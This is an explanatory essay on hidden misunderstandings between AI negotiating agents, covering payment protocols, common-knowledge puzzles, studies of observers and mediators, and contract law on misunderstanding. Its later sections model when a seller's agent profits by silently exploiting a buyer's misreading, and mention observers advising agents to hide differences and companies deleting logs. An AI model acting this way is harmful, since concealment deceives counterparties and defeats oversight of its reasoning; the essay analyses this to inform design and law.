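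An example in AP2's *A2A Extension*, from an earlier version of the protocol, shows that a valid message can contain both exact and vague terms. The user's permission expires at 15:00 UTC on 16 September 2025, the purchase must be refundable, and the goods are described as "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". Software can enforce the expiry time to the second, but signing the message doesn't determine which shoes count as "cool".

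Signatures are still useful if a dispute arises. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) requires businesses to sign the price and the list of items, so they can't later deny having offered them. In the sensor order, signatures would prove that both agents accepted "delivered within 10 days". They wouldn't show what each agent took the phrase to mean, because both would sign the same words.

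The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group best known for passwordless login, announced in April that it would develop standards for payments by AI agents. It will draw on AP2 and on Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's system for proving what a user authorised. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, warns of "semantic fragmentation" if competing protocols represent consent and its limits in different ways. A common standard would reduce that risk, but two agents that follow it can still disagree about what an ordinary word in a contract means.

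### Giving agents a shared vocabulary

Yuan and colleagues propose a fuller semantic layer. Each request would include its goal in a form software can check, along with what must be true before and after the work. It would also give units for quantities and time zones for times. If two companies used different vocabularies, a translator would convert one into the other. If the conversion was ambiguous or lost information, the system would ask for clarification or refer the question to a human.

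In the sensor deal, a program could check "arrival at the buyer's factory by 23:59 local time on 11 March" against a delivery record. But somebody still has to decide whether the seller's "delivery" means the same as the buyer's "arrival". If the translator confidently gets this wrong, it will produce two tidy records that hide the disagreement.

In *G2CP*, Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026) tested a narrower approach for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. All the agents use one knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them. An agent sends a command that starts from the database entry for bearing B-4521 and follows the links to its repair procedures, instead of asking in words how to repair "the bearing". In tests on 500 synthetic scenarios and 21 real maintenance cases, the system improved the accuracy of completed tasks by 34% and shortened messages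 by 73% compared with agents that wrote to each other in free text.

The agents can't confuse two bearings because they use the same identifier for each one. That works inside a single company, where people have cleaned up the database and matched duplicate entries in advance. A buyer and a seller normally have separate databases. They could share a catalogue of part numbers, which would prevent confusion over which sensor the buyer had ordered. A shared catalogue of obligations, with separate entries for arrival and handover, would be harder to build but more useful for the delivery clause. A language model would still have to choose the right entry, so an agent could misread its principal's instructions and pick the wrong one before it sent anything.

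### Attaching each side's interpretation

In *Have your AI call my AI* (November 2026), the marketing writer Seth Godin suggested a simpler remedy in which two people describe their deal in plain English, their AIs turn it into a written contract, and each AI's interpretation becomes an appendix.

If the sensor agents did this, the buyer's appendix might read "at the factory by 11 March" and the seller's "with a carrier by 15 March". Anyone who read both would see the problem, but the comparison has to happen before the parties sign. Otherwise, they would sign a contract with two contradictory appendices.

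As with case tests, the agents should write their interpretations separately so that neither can copy the other. The interpretations also need to be specific, since an appendix that reads "the seller must deliver promptly and as agreed" adds nothing. Godin's proposal is a short blog post, and no published experiment seems to have tested it.

### Why confirmations have to stop somewhere

Suppose the agents do discover the difference and settle on arrival by 11 March. The buyer's agent sends the new date and the seller's agent confirms it. The seller's agent doesn't know whether its confirmation arrived, so the buyer's agent confirms the confirmation, but then it doesn't know whether its own message arrived. Common ground in the strict sense, which philosophers and computer scientists call common knowledge, requires both agents to know the date, both to know that they both know it, and so on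 without end.

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that no number of messages can create common knowledge if any message might get lost. They used a puzzle about two generals who will win only if they attack together and who communicate by messengers the enemy may capture. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will.

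Suppose some plan works, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so that general must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message gets lost, because otherwise the sender would attack alone. So a plan without the last message would also work, which contradicts the assumption that this plan needed the fewest. Only a plan that needs no messages avoids this contradiction, and generals who won't attack without an agreement don't have one.

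Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, published in 1989, shows that this can affect what rational parties do. In a version with the sensor companies, the buyer sometimes gets an urgent order. When it does, both sides gain $5,000 by switching to a faster schedule, but a company that switches alone loses $20,000. Urgent orders occur less than half the time, and only the buyer learns of them directly. When one comes in, the buyer's computer automatically notifies the seller's, and the two computers automatically confirm each message they receive until one gets lost. Each message has a small chance ε of getting lost.

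A seller that receives nothing will assume there is no urgent order and keep to the normal schedule. Now take a buyer that has sent a notice and received no confirmation. Either the notice got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that the notice got lost is therefore

ε / [ε + (1 − ε)ε] = 1 / (2 − ε),

which is slightly more than half. If ε is 1%, it is 50.3%. Switching would give the buyer an expected loss of about $7,560, so it also keeps to the normal schedule. The seller can apply the same reasoning to its unanswered confirmation, and then the buyer to its next one. Even after 50 confirmations, neither company switches, if both reason perfectly and expect the other to do so.

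But the companies can avoid this by agreeing on a rule that stops after one message. The buyer switches when it sends the notice, and the seller switches when it receives it. With a 1% chance of loss, the buyer expects to gain

0.99 × $5,000 − 0.01 × $20,000 = $4,750,

and a seller that receives the notice knows that the buyer has switched. They still don't have common knowledge of the urgent order, but they coordinate 99% of the time.

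Courts have long needed a similar rule. In the English case *Adams v Lindsell* (1818), a seller had offered wool by post, and the court held that the buyer's acceptance took effect when the buyer posted it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, each side would have to wait for the other's confirmation "ad infinitum".

Both theoretical results concern whether messages arrive. Even with a perfect channel, the sensor agents could mean different things by "delivered", and more confirmations would not help. They need a different kind of check, and they can stop checking once the remaining risk is small enough.

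In the earlier example, the buyer's agent began with a 20% chance of a mismatch, and a reassuring answer about 16 March reduced it to 2.4%. Suppose both agents then fill in a form with the event and the deadline, and this exposes 80% of the mismatches that the question missed, such as a seller that means arrival but counts business days. If the forms match, the chance of a mismatch falls to

0.004 / (0.004 + 0.80) ≈ 0.5%.

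This remaining chance is the residual ambiguity. With $5,000 at stake, the expected loss is about $25, so it isn't worth paying $50 for another check.

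## Can an observer or mediator spot the difference?

An observer can spot a hidden disagreement if it learns how each side interprets a term, but the conversation alone often doesn't reveal this. Models that read transcripts find many of the misunderstandings that people reveal, but they also raise many false alarms. A neutral mediator that hears each side in private has a better chance of spotting the disagreement, provided both sides tell it the truth. The evidence comes from recorded conversations between people, language models that played groups of people, human negotiations, and trading games between AI agents. None of these studies measured whether a third party could detect a hidden disagreement between AI negotiators.

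### Four beliefs about one phrase

Zhu and colleagues track four things each time a speaker refers to something: what the speaker means, what the listener understands, what the speaker thinks the listener understood, and what the listener thinks the speaker meant. They designed the scheme for landmarks on a map, but it also applies to contract terms. For example, a seller's agent might write "delivered within 10 days" and mean that the goods will be handed to a carrier by then.

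| Situation | Seller means | Buyer understands | Seller thinks the buyer understood | Buyer thinks the seller meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reading | Handover | Handover | Handover | Handover |
| Silent divergence | Handover | Arrival | Handover | Arrival |
| Only the seller has noticed | Handover | Arrival | Arrival | Arrival |
| Only the buyer has noticed | Handover | Arrival | Handover | Handover |
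| Both have noticed | Handover | Arrival | Arrival | Handover |

The divergence is silent when the agents read the deal differently and each assumes the other shares its reading. Neither then has a reason to ask, because its own beliefs about the deal are consistent.

If only the seller has noticed, an observer can't count on it to answer a question honestly.

### How well a model inferred the beliefs

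Zhu and colleagues tested the scheme on the Map Task conversations, in which two people discussed slightly different maps. They took the labels for what each person meant or understood from Li and colleagues, and used GPT-5 to infer what each person believed about the other. One of the researchers then labelled 60 examples without seeing GPT-5's answers, and the labels matched for 82% of the speakers' beliefs and 80% of the listeners'. GPT-5's guesses resemble those of a careful reader, although there was no way to check what the people had believed.

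The scheme found 45 of the 69 misunderstandings in the test conversations, or 65%. Without the beliefs about the other person, it found only 26%, all through a rule that flags landmarks appearing twice on one map. These figures don't count false alarms.

GPT-5 also had two advantages that an observer of a negotiation would normally lack. It saw both maps and could use what the two people said later. When Zhu and colleagues first tried to infer beliefs from the immediate context alone, the results were worse than those from giving the same answer every time. Many divergences became recognisable only after a correction, a contradiction or a failure. In the sensor deal, the late shipment might be the first sign of disagreement.

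The researchers turn the beliefs into a score for how badly a conversation needs an intervention:

F⁻ = 0.15U + 0.20C + 0.30H + 0.35V.

U is the uncertainty in the listener's reply, C is visible contradiction or repair, H is the hazard from differences between the maps, and V is the conflict between the four beliefs. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers chose their weights in the score by hand. A confident "agreed" gives U and C values of 0.05 each, which together add less than 0.02 to the score. If neither side has noticed the divergence, V is 0.95 and adds 0.33. Almost none of the warning comes from the listener's behavior, so an observer that sees only friendly agreement has to learn about the conflicting beliefs some other way.

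Zhu and colleagues then used the score to train a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to decide when to intervene. The model played one participant and had only that person's information. Of 278 test moments, 120 called for an intervention. The two best-behaved versions reached an F1 of about 0.42, compared with 0.34 for a version trained with DPO, a standard method that teaches a model to prefer one response over another. But the untrained model already scored 0.41, and it reached about 0.50 when the researchers showed it five worked examples.

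Another trained version intervened every time and had an F1 of 0.60, higher than all of these. It caught all 120 moments, and 43% of its interventions were warranted. F1 doesn't account for how annoying the other 57% would be. Still, if a question costs $50 and a missed mismatch costs $5,000, asking every time is a reasonable policy, and it needs no observer. The test also couldn't show whether the interventions would have cleared anything up, because nobody replied to them.

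### Prompts that slow a conversation down

A friction intervention is a prompt that makes the parties stop and examine an assumption. In the sensor negotiation, an observer might write, "Before you settle the price, what exactly has to happen by the tenth day?" The question doesn't favour either reading, and both agents can answer it without admitting a mistake.

Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to write such prompts. Their method, FAAF, splits the work into describing where the participants' beliefs conflict and writing an intervention that addresses the conflict. They used two group tasks, choosing cards to test a logical rule and working out the weights of coloured blocks. People rarely intervene this way on their own (about 3.5 times per group in the card task), so the researchers had GPT-4o write and score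 thousands of examples.

For each pair of a better and a worse intervention, training minimises

[1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′)]².

ΔR measures how much training has shifted the model towards the better intervention when it also has a description of the conflict. ΔR′ measures the same shift without the description, and β sets the scale. Using both terms worked better than using either alone in most comparisons.

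GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred FAAF's interventions to those of a simpler baseline in 75.7% of comparisons on the card task, and on the blocks task in 90.9% for real transcripts and 91.5% for simulated ones. It preferred DPO's interventions to the same baseline's in 70.8%, 89.0% and 82.9% of comparisons, respectively. GPT-4o had also written the training examples, so it may have favoured its own style, and the test didn't include anyone's response to the interventions. Nath and colleagues also warn that too much friction could stop a conversation. They suggest limiting how often the agent speaks, or letting it intervene only when the task is at risk.

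In a follow-up, *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (AAMAS, 2026), Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy had language models play the participants and let the conversations continue after each intervention. Groups with a FAAF agent solved the card task 48.5% of the time, compared with 41.8% for groups with a DPO agent. When the researchers told participants to acknowledge the interventions but not act on them, the rates were 52.6% and 42.8%.

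The blocks task shows why quick agreement can be a bad sign. Groups with a DPO agent agreed on slightly more facts than groups with a FAAF agent (5.7 against 5.1), but their average error rate was 16.6%, compared with 7.1%. Every group had an intervention agent, so the experiment doesn't show how well groups would have done without one.

These results don't transfer easily to contracts. The blocks have true weights, whereas "delivered" has no correct reading for an observer to steer the parties towards. GPT-4o also measured common ground by counting the statements that participants agreed on. By that measure, two agents that both confirmed "delivered within 10 days" would have increased their common ground, even if they read "delivered" differently. In the full version of *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) acknowledge that repeating and rephrasing can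 produce shared beliefs that are consistent but "not necessarily identical".

### What a transcript leaves out

In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find misunderstandings in real conversations. They used 200 online chats in which one person helped another fix a problem with the Ubuntu operating system. Three computer science students marked 266 places where the two people's differing assumptions had disrupted the chat.

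GPT-4o flagged 495 places. It found 71% of the marked disruptions, but only 40% of its flags matched one. The students also often disagreed with each other. When the researchers scored the students against each other in the same way, the three pairs averaged an F1 of 53, compared with 51 for GPT-4o. Some of GPT-4o's false alarms may therefore have been real problems that the students overlooked.

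GPT-4o was better at judging whether the users had solved the problem than whether they had misunderstood each other. Its ratings of success correlated strongly with the students' ratings (rank correlation 0.78), but it agreed with them much less on whether a chat contained any disruption (Cohen's kappa 0.38). Similarly, a model that can tell whether a negotiation went well may be much worse at telling whether the parties understood each other.

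The model did best when somebody openly asked for a correction. In one case it missed, a helper suggested a program called nmap and the other person wrote, "how about nmap?" The helper took this as a suggestion and replied that they had already suggested nmap. In the next message, the person explained that they had wanted to know how to use it.

The students could mark the 266 disruptions only because each had left some trace in the chat, so the 71% likely overstates how many hidden disagreements a similar observer would find. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a newer one would probably read the same chats better, but no reader could recover a delivery date that neither agent wrote down.

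Actions can supply some of what the words leave out. Obiso, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue*, track beliefs with three rules: people believe what they say, what they do and what they see. They then measure how easily a person could accept a new statement. In one version of the measure,

alignment = (possible situations in which the statement is true and fits the evidence) / (all situations the person considers possible),

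and friction rises as alignment falls.

In the sensor deal, both agents would readily accept "the goods will be delivered within 10 days", because it is true in every situation that either considers possible. The buyer's agent would also readily accept "the goods will reach the factory by 11 March", but the seller's agent expects to ship as late as the 15th. An observer that tracked only what the agents said would record the same belief for both. If it could also see that the buyer had scheduled production for 12 March and the seller had booked a carrier for the same day, it would have good reason to ask whether they meant the same thing.

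### Hearing each side in private

Few companies would give an outside observer access to their production schedules, but they might answer a few questions. A mediator could ask each agent separately which event meets the deadline and by what date. The answers would fill in the first two columns of the table of beliefs, and asking each agent what it thinks the other expects would fill in the remaining two. A seller's agent that honestly answers "the buyer probably expects arrival" reveals that it already knows about the difference.

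The mediator could also interview the principals and learn, for example, that the factory manager needs the sensors on the factory floor by the 11th. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that interviews a person before a negotiation. It is instructed to ask questions that help the person clarify their preferences, priorities and limits, without proposing outcomes. A second program reviews each message before the person sees it.

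How much a mediator helps depends on what it knows about each side. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had AI agents trade two resources, either directly or through a mediator running on the same model. The mediator proposed a trade, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it. When the mediator knew exactly how much each side valued each resource, the trades came close to the largest possible joint gain. When it knew only which resource each side preferred, or less, the agents did better trading directly. The researchers gave the mediator true information, whereas a real one would have to rely on what the parties told it. They also measured only the gains from trade, not whether the agents misunderstood each other.

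*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) describes the closest test with real negotiators. An information fiduciary is a third party that receives confidential information and must not use it against the person who disclosed it. In January 2026, pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately for three minutes, and a second GPT-4.1 agent used both interviews to draft a new deal. The new deal replaced the old one only if both people accepted it.

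Both parties accepted the mediator's draft in 65 of 75 pairs. Average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for pairs without the mediator. The drafts almost never changed the price, but they added terms such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements contained anything besides a price, but all 75 drafts did. Part of the gain in satisfaction may come from the extra attention, because the other pairs had no interview.

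Yang and Nyarko's experiment measured whether the mediator led to better deals, but it didn't ask the two sides how they read any term. Nobody knows, then, whether the mediator removed hidden disagreements, filled gaps that neither side had considered, or added new ambiguities. The nearest measure is a survey question about whether the agreement was "clear, unambiguous, and easy to implement". The average rating was 6.21 out of 7 from people with the mediator and 6.17 from people without it. Most people without the mediator had an agreement that stated only a price, and they still considered it very clear.

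The timing of the interviews helps negotiators protect their bargaining position. Once the price is fixed, a buyer can reveal an urgent deadline with much less risk of paying extra for it. Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer preferred. Only 42% recommended that location before the auction, but 94% of the winners did afterwards.

The method must change to handle hidden disagreements, because the two sides understand their original deal differently. Suppose the mediator proposes arrival by 11 March for $51,200, to cover the faster carrier. The buyer's agent thinks it already has arrival by 11 March for $50,000, so it refuses. If the mediator proposes the same date for $50,000, the seller's agent sees a new cost of $1,200 and refuses too. Either way, they fall back on the ambiguous clause. So while either side can still walk away,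 the mediator has to tell both that their readings differ.

### Confidentiality, trust and shared blind spots

A mediator's false alarm does the most harm if the seller uses it to reopen the price. Frequent false alarms could also teach the agents to ignore the mediator. A mediator should therefore confirm a suspected difference with a concrete case before announcing it.

To check a delivery clause, the mediator needs an event and a date, but not the highest price the buyer would pay. Asking only for what it needs limits the damage from a leak, since agents can use private information against each other. In direct trades between copies of GPT-6 Sol, Erdogan and colleagues found that showing each agent the other's exact valuations, instead of just the order of its preferences, reduced joint gains from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%. With Claude Sonnet 5, it raised them from 72.1% to 85.6%,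 so secrecy isn't always better for the pair.

Even telling the two sides that their readings differ reveals information, since the seller can guess that the buyer has the earlier deadline. Cryptography can keep the answers secret. Each side splits its answer between two servers, which can together compute whether the answers match, but neither server can read the answers alone. If the servers' operators collude, they can recover both answers.

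Both sides also need a reason to trust whoever runs the mediator. Yang and Nyarko discuss an objection by the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen that a for-profit platform can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Andrew Tuch replies that the law often deals with people who owe duties to several parties. A marketplace that earns a commission on each completed sale would have a conflict of interest, because finding a hidden disagreement might end the deal.

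An observer that works for only one side is even riskier. Zhu and colleagues warn that software for detecting differences in belief could help someone exploit those differences. A seller's private observer might notice that the buyer expects arrival and advise the seller's agent not to mention it.

The mediator may also share a blind spot with one of the negotiators, since even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Suppose the mediator runs on the same model as the buyer's agent and also takes "delivered" to mean "arrived". If the seller's agent says, "We'll deliver by the deadline," the mediator may record this as a promise that the goods will arrive by then and report that the two sides agree.

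A reassuring report can be much weaker evidence if the mediator shares the buyer's habits. In the earlier example, the chance of a mismatch fell from 20% to 2.4% after a reassuring answer to a question that exposed 90% of mismatches. If a mediator with the buyer's habits would find only half of them, the remaining chance is 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. Using a model from another developer may help. Comparing forms that the two agents fill in separately would also help, because the mediator then doesn't have to interpret "delivered".

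## What happens if the difference surfaces after signing, and who gains from silence?

If the difference surfaces after signing, a court may enforce one side's reading or decide that there was never a contract. In American law the result depends largely on what each side knew, or should have known, about the other's reading. A party that notices the difference and keeps quiet can gain, because the other side may never complain and may be unable to prove what the silent party knew. The legal evidence comes from disputes between people and companies, plus one case about trading programs. The only experiment in this section put language-model agents in games where a contract couldn't cover everything that mattered, which is a different problem from misreading a term.

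### Two ships and a shipment of chicken

In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), the case of the two ships called Peerless, the buyers refused the cotton that came on the December ship because they had meant the October one. The seller's lawyer argued that the buyers' intention was irrelevant unless they had stated it when they made the contract. One of the judges, Chief Baron Pollock, compared the deal to buying wine from a named estate when two estates have that name. The buyers' lawyer then argued that there was "no consensus ad idem", meaning the parties had not agreed on the same thing. The Court of Exchequer stopped him and gave judgment for the buyers.

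The judges decided only that the buyers' defence would succeed if the facts in it were true. They made no finding about what anyone had meant. They also gave no reasons, so the famous Latin phrase comes from a lawyer's argument, not the court's holding.

If a court treated the sensor order the same way, the buyer couldn't claim damages on 12 March for a missed deadline, and the seller couldn't demand its $50,000. But the buyer would have to bear the cost of its idle production line.

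A court can also decide that one reading was better. In *Frigaliment* (1960), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, a Swiss company ordered frozen "chicken" from a New York exporter. It said it wanted young birds for broiling and frying, but the larger birds it received were stewing hens. Judge Friendly began, "The issue is, what is chicken?" and considered dictionaries, trade witnesses, cables, government regulations and prices. The buyer had offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds. Young birds of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, while the exporter could get stewing hens for 30. Friendly thought the buyer couldn't have expected the exporter to sell at a loss on purpose.

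The buyer lost because, as the plaintiff, it had to prove that "chicken" had the narrower meaning. Friendly didn't need to decide whether the buyer had wanted only young birds. A sensor buyer that sued over a late delivery would similarly have to prove that "delivered" meant arrival. That reading would look more plausible if other suppliers charged about $50,000 with transport to the factory included.

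The exporter's officer in the chicken deal testified that he had asked the Swiss buyer's go-between what kind of chickens were wanted, and that the answer was "any kind of chickens". This helped the exporter in court, although the buyer objected that the go-between had no authority to explain its order. The exporter and its own supplier cleared up the ambiguity that the exporter later litigated with the buyer. The supplier asked a better question, whether the exporter wanted "fowl or frying chickens". A day or two after the buyer had accepted, the supplier also asked the exporter to change "chickens" to "stewing chickens" in its order.

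### What each side knew

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. It isn't a statute, but states can take up its rules. New Mexico, for example, uses one of them in an instruction to juries, as NMOneSource's *Mutual assent; definition* shows. Section 20 deals with whether a misunderstanding prevents a contract, and Open Casebook's *Formation* gives its text. Section 201 deals with whose meaning prevails. Together they produce these results when the difference is material:

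| What the parties knew | Result | In the sensor deal |
|---|---|---|
| Both meant the same thing | Their shared meaning governs | Both meant handover, so arrival on 16 March isn't late in itself |
| Neither knew of the difference or had reason to | No contract | Each comes from a trade where "delivered" has only one meaning, and has seen no sign of the other |
| One knew and the other didn't | The unaware side's meaning governs | The seller realises that the buyer expects arrival by 11 March and signs anyway |
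| One had reason to know and the other didn't | The meaning of the side with no reason to know governs | The buyer's agent received a shipping plan with pickup on 15 March and never read it |
| Both knew, or both had reason to know | No contract | Each had messages from the other that pointed to a different deadline |

In the middle rows, the outcome favours whichever party was less able to see the problem. If only the seller knew of it, the seller must meet the buyer's deadline, even though the words also fit the seller's reading. If both were equally aware or equally unaware, neither can impose its reading on the other.

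The case is harder when the seller knew of the difference and the buyer did not, but should have. Section 20(2)(a) favours the buyer, because it rules out the buyer's meaning only if the buyer actually knew. But a party that knows something also has reason to know it, so one could argue that both had reason to know and there was no contract. The first interpretation seems more sensible, because under the second a seller could stay quiet on purpose and then escape the deal by pointing out that the buyer had been careless.

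The phrase "reason to know" could matter a great deal for AI agents. If the buyer's agent mentions that production starts on 12 March, the seller's agent has an obvious clue. If there was no such clue, but any good model would have flagged "delivered" when asked to check, the Restatement's text doesn't specify whether a company that never asked had reason to know. A court that decided it did would give companies a strong reason to run the check, but might also find that both sides had reason to know and that there was no contract.

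In *The Effect of Misunderstanding on Contract Formation and Reformation*, Palmer objected that an early draft of these rules would deny a contract in some cases where courts should find one, and find one in some where they shouldn't.

The rule is different for a gap that neither side considered. If the agents never thought about partial delivery, section 204 lets a court supply a reasonable term, and the parties then have a contract that includes the court's term.

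### Whose knowledge counts when software agrees

The rules depend on what a party knew, which makes them awkward to apply when no person at either company read the deal. The best-known case so far is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2's program had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate on an exchange run by Quoine. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had been mistaken and that this invalidated the contracts. A majority of four judges held Quoine liable, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports.

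Both sides' programs were deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same outputs), so the court looked for knowledge in the person who programmed them. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and had tried to take advantage of this. The court considered the whole period from the programming to the contract. As *Algorithmic Contracts* explains, a user who discovers the other side's possible mistake and leaves the program running to exploit it therefore also counts as knowing. The court found no such knowledge at B2C2.

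Judge Mance dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

The difference between the two approaches would matter more for a language model. Suppose the seller's agent writes in its private reasoning, "The buyer seems to expect arrival by the 11th", and then accepts without mentioning it. The model's developer doesn't know about the sensors, and the seller's sales manager told the agent to get at least $48,000 but didn't follow the negotiation. If only the programmer's or user's knowledge counts, nobody knew. But a reasonable person reading the agent's reasoning would see the problem at once. *Quoine* doesn't settle this, because a deterministic program doesn't form a new view of its counterparty during a deal.

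The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), adopted in July 2024 by the United Nations body for international trade law, covers both kinds of system. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a system's actions to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone doesn't change that attribution.

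Article 7 would work against the factory manager whose own agent misread "we need these within 10 days". The agent's acceptance counts as the buyer's, and the buyer can't escape it merely by saying it never expected its agent to accept handover.

Under an exception in Article 8, which countries can leave out, the other side can't rely on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected if that side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. This would help a buyer whose agent ordered 100,000 sensors instead of 1,000. It would probably do little for the delivery clause, because the buyer sent its agent to accept a ten-day deadline. These articles deal with a system's actions and leave open whether what the system worked out about the other side counts as its user's knowledge.

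Ordinary agency law usually treats a human agent's relevant knowledge as the principal's. But Deborah DeMott, who led the American Law Institute's latest restatement of agency law, argues in a forthcoming article that an AI agent is a tool and not an agent in the legal sense. Mik (2026) reviews the article in *A Warning on Agentic AI* and agrees. DeMott nevertheless thinks that imputing an AI system's knowledge to its user could simplify litigation. Mik is more cautious, because the rule was made for knowledge in human brains, and a company could be deemed to know everything its model "knows".

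A court might avoid that result with a narrower rule that considers only what the agent wrote down or received during the negotiation, and ignores what is stored in the model's weights. The note about 11 March would count, but the model's general knowledge of shipping customs wouldn't. This rule is a suggestion, not existing law.

### When the law allows silence

Courts don't require negotiators to correct every mistake they notice. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), which the Singapore Court of Appeal discusses at length, a racehorse trainer bought oats after seeing a sample. He thought the oats were old, but they were new. The trainer was still bound if the farmer knew only that he was wrong about the oats' age, but the farmer couldn't hold him to the deal if he knew the trainer believed he was being *promised* old oats.

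Of the four beliefs described in the section on observers, the legally relevant one is the seller's belief about what the buyer thinks the seller meant.

English law sometimes allows a party to stay silent about the other side's mistake. In a 2008 case, two companies were settling a claim over a ship's delay, and an employee on one side used the wrong date for the end of unloading. An employee on the other side noticed the error and decided to say nothing. The court upheld the settlement because the date was only a reason for agreeing to the sum, and the parties had never made it a term.

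Suppose the sensor buyer wrongly believes that the seller has a warehouse nearby. The seller can probably keep quiet, provided it hasn't misled the buyer. But if the seller knows that the buyer reads "delivered" as a promise of arrival, the mistake concerns the promise itself. An agent given a general instruction such as "don't volunteer information" may miss the difference.

Legal systems also differ in what happens next. Under the Restatement, the seller that knew of the difference has to meet the buyer's deadline. Under the Singapore court's account of the common law, the contract is void if one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about a term. If that side didn't know but should have, a Singapore court can set the contract aside where that side also behaved unconscionably. English courts seem to doubt that this power exists.

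### When silence pays

Suppose the seller has noticed the difference before signing. If it speaks up, it expects to have to pay $1,200 for a faster carrier. Staying silent pays if

G > r(D + T + wA).

G is what the seller gains by avoiding the conversation, r is the chance that the buyer later raises a dispute, D is what the dispute costs the seller, and T is the value of the trust it loses. The chance that the seller loses a dispute is w, and A is what it must pay if it does.

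Let G be $1,200, r 40%, D and T $500 each, and A the $5,000 that the delay costs the buyer. Suppose first that the court ignores who knew what, and that the seller has a 30% chance of losing. The expected cost of silence is

0.4 × ($500 + $500 + 0.3 × $5,000) = $1,000,

so the seller gains $200 by saying nothing.

Now add a rule that the unaware party's reading prevails. If k is the chance that the buyer can prove the seller's knowledge, the seller's chance of losing becomes

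w = k + (1 − k) × 0.3.

With k at 50%, w is 65% and silence costs an expected $1,700, so the seller should speak up. In this example, speaking up is cheaper than silence whenever the chance of exposure is above about 14%.

AI agents could make exposure more likely because they can leave a complete record of their messages and sometimes of their reasoning, whereas an employee who noticed the buyer's mistake can deny it later. But a company might respond by deleting its logs or by not having its agent look for differences. A rule that counted only actual knowledge would reward companies for not looking. The "reason to know" test reduces that incentive.

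The law does little to discourage silence when the amount at stake is small. Many buyers won't sue over $5,000, because the case would cost more than they could win. If r falls to 10%, the expected cost of silence is at most $600, even for a seller that is certain to lose if sued, so the seller profits from silence under either rule. This worries me more than the details of section 20, because companies are mainly giving agents small purchases to handle.

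Repeat business can give the seller a reason to speak up even if no court will ever ask what it knew. If the buyer orders every month and the seller stands to lose $3,000 in trust instead of $500, the expected cost of silence rises to $2,000 under the original 40% chance of dispute, so the seller should speak up. Between strangers on a marketplace, the trust at stake, T, may be close to zero unless the marketplace keeps a record of disputes.

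G can also be larger than the price of a carrier. If there is a 20% chance that the buyer walks away on hearing the truth, the seller risks its $5,000 profit as well, and G becomes

0.8 × $1,200 + 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,960.

That is more than the $1,700 cost of silence in the example with the rule, so the seller would keep quiet after all. The seller is most tempted to keep quiet when the difference would have prevented the deal, which is also when the buyer most needs to know about it.

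A depends on the legal system. Under the American Restatement, a seller that knew of the difference may have to pay for the buyer's idle factory, so its risk grows with the buyer's harm. If the contract is void, the seller mainly loses the sale and may have to collect its sensors. A buyer facing a $20,000 loss would be much better off under the Restatement, assuming it can prove what the seller knew.

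Misunderstanding can also be a convenient excuse. Suppose both sides meant arrival, but the price of the sensors falls to $40,000 before they ship. The buyer could save $10,000 by pretending it had meant something else, so there was never a contract. If the agents recorded their answers to a few concrete cases before signing, the seller would have good evidence against this. The same record would stop a seller from inventing a reading after missing a deadline.

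### Ambiguity that both sides accept

Some negotiators leave a text ambiguous on purpose, sometimes for good reasons. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. In 1967 the United Nations Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without saying whether this meant all of them. Governments knew that they read the phrase differently, but a more precise version might not have passed. The resolution was adopted, and people have argued about its meaning ever since.

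Companies do something similar. Merger agreements often let the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change" in the target's business, and many set no numerical threshold for such a change. The legal scholars Albert Choi and George Triantis have argued that this vagueness can be useful even when a precise term would cost little to draft. Going to court over a vague term is expensive, so a party is less likely to invoke it without a strong case. The court can also use information that nobody had at signing. This argument works best for large deals, where a lawsuit is a realistic threat. For a sensor order, the expense would more likely keep a buyer with a good claim from suing.

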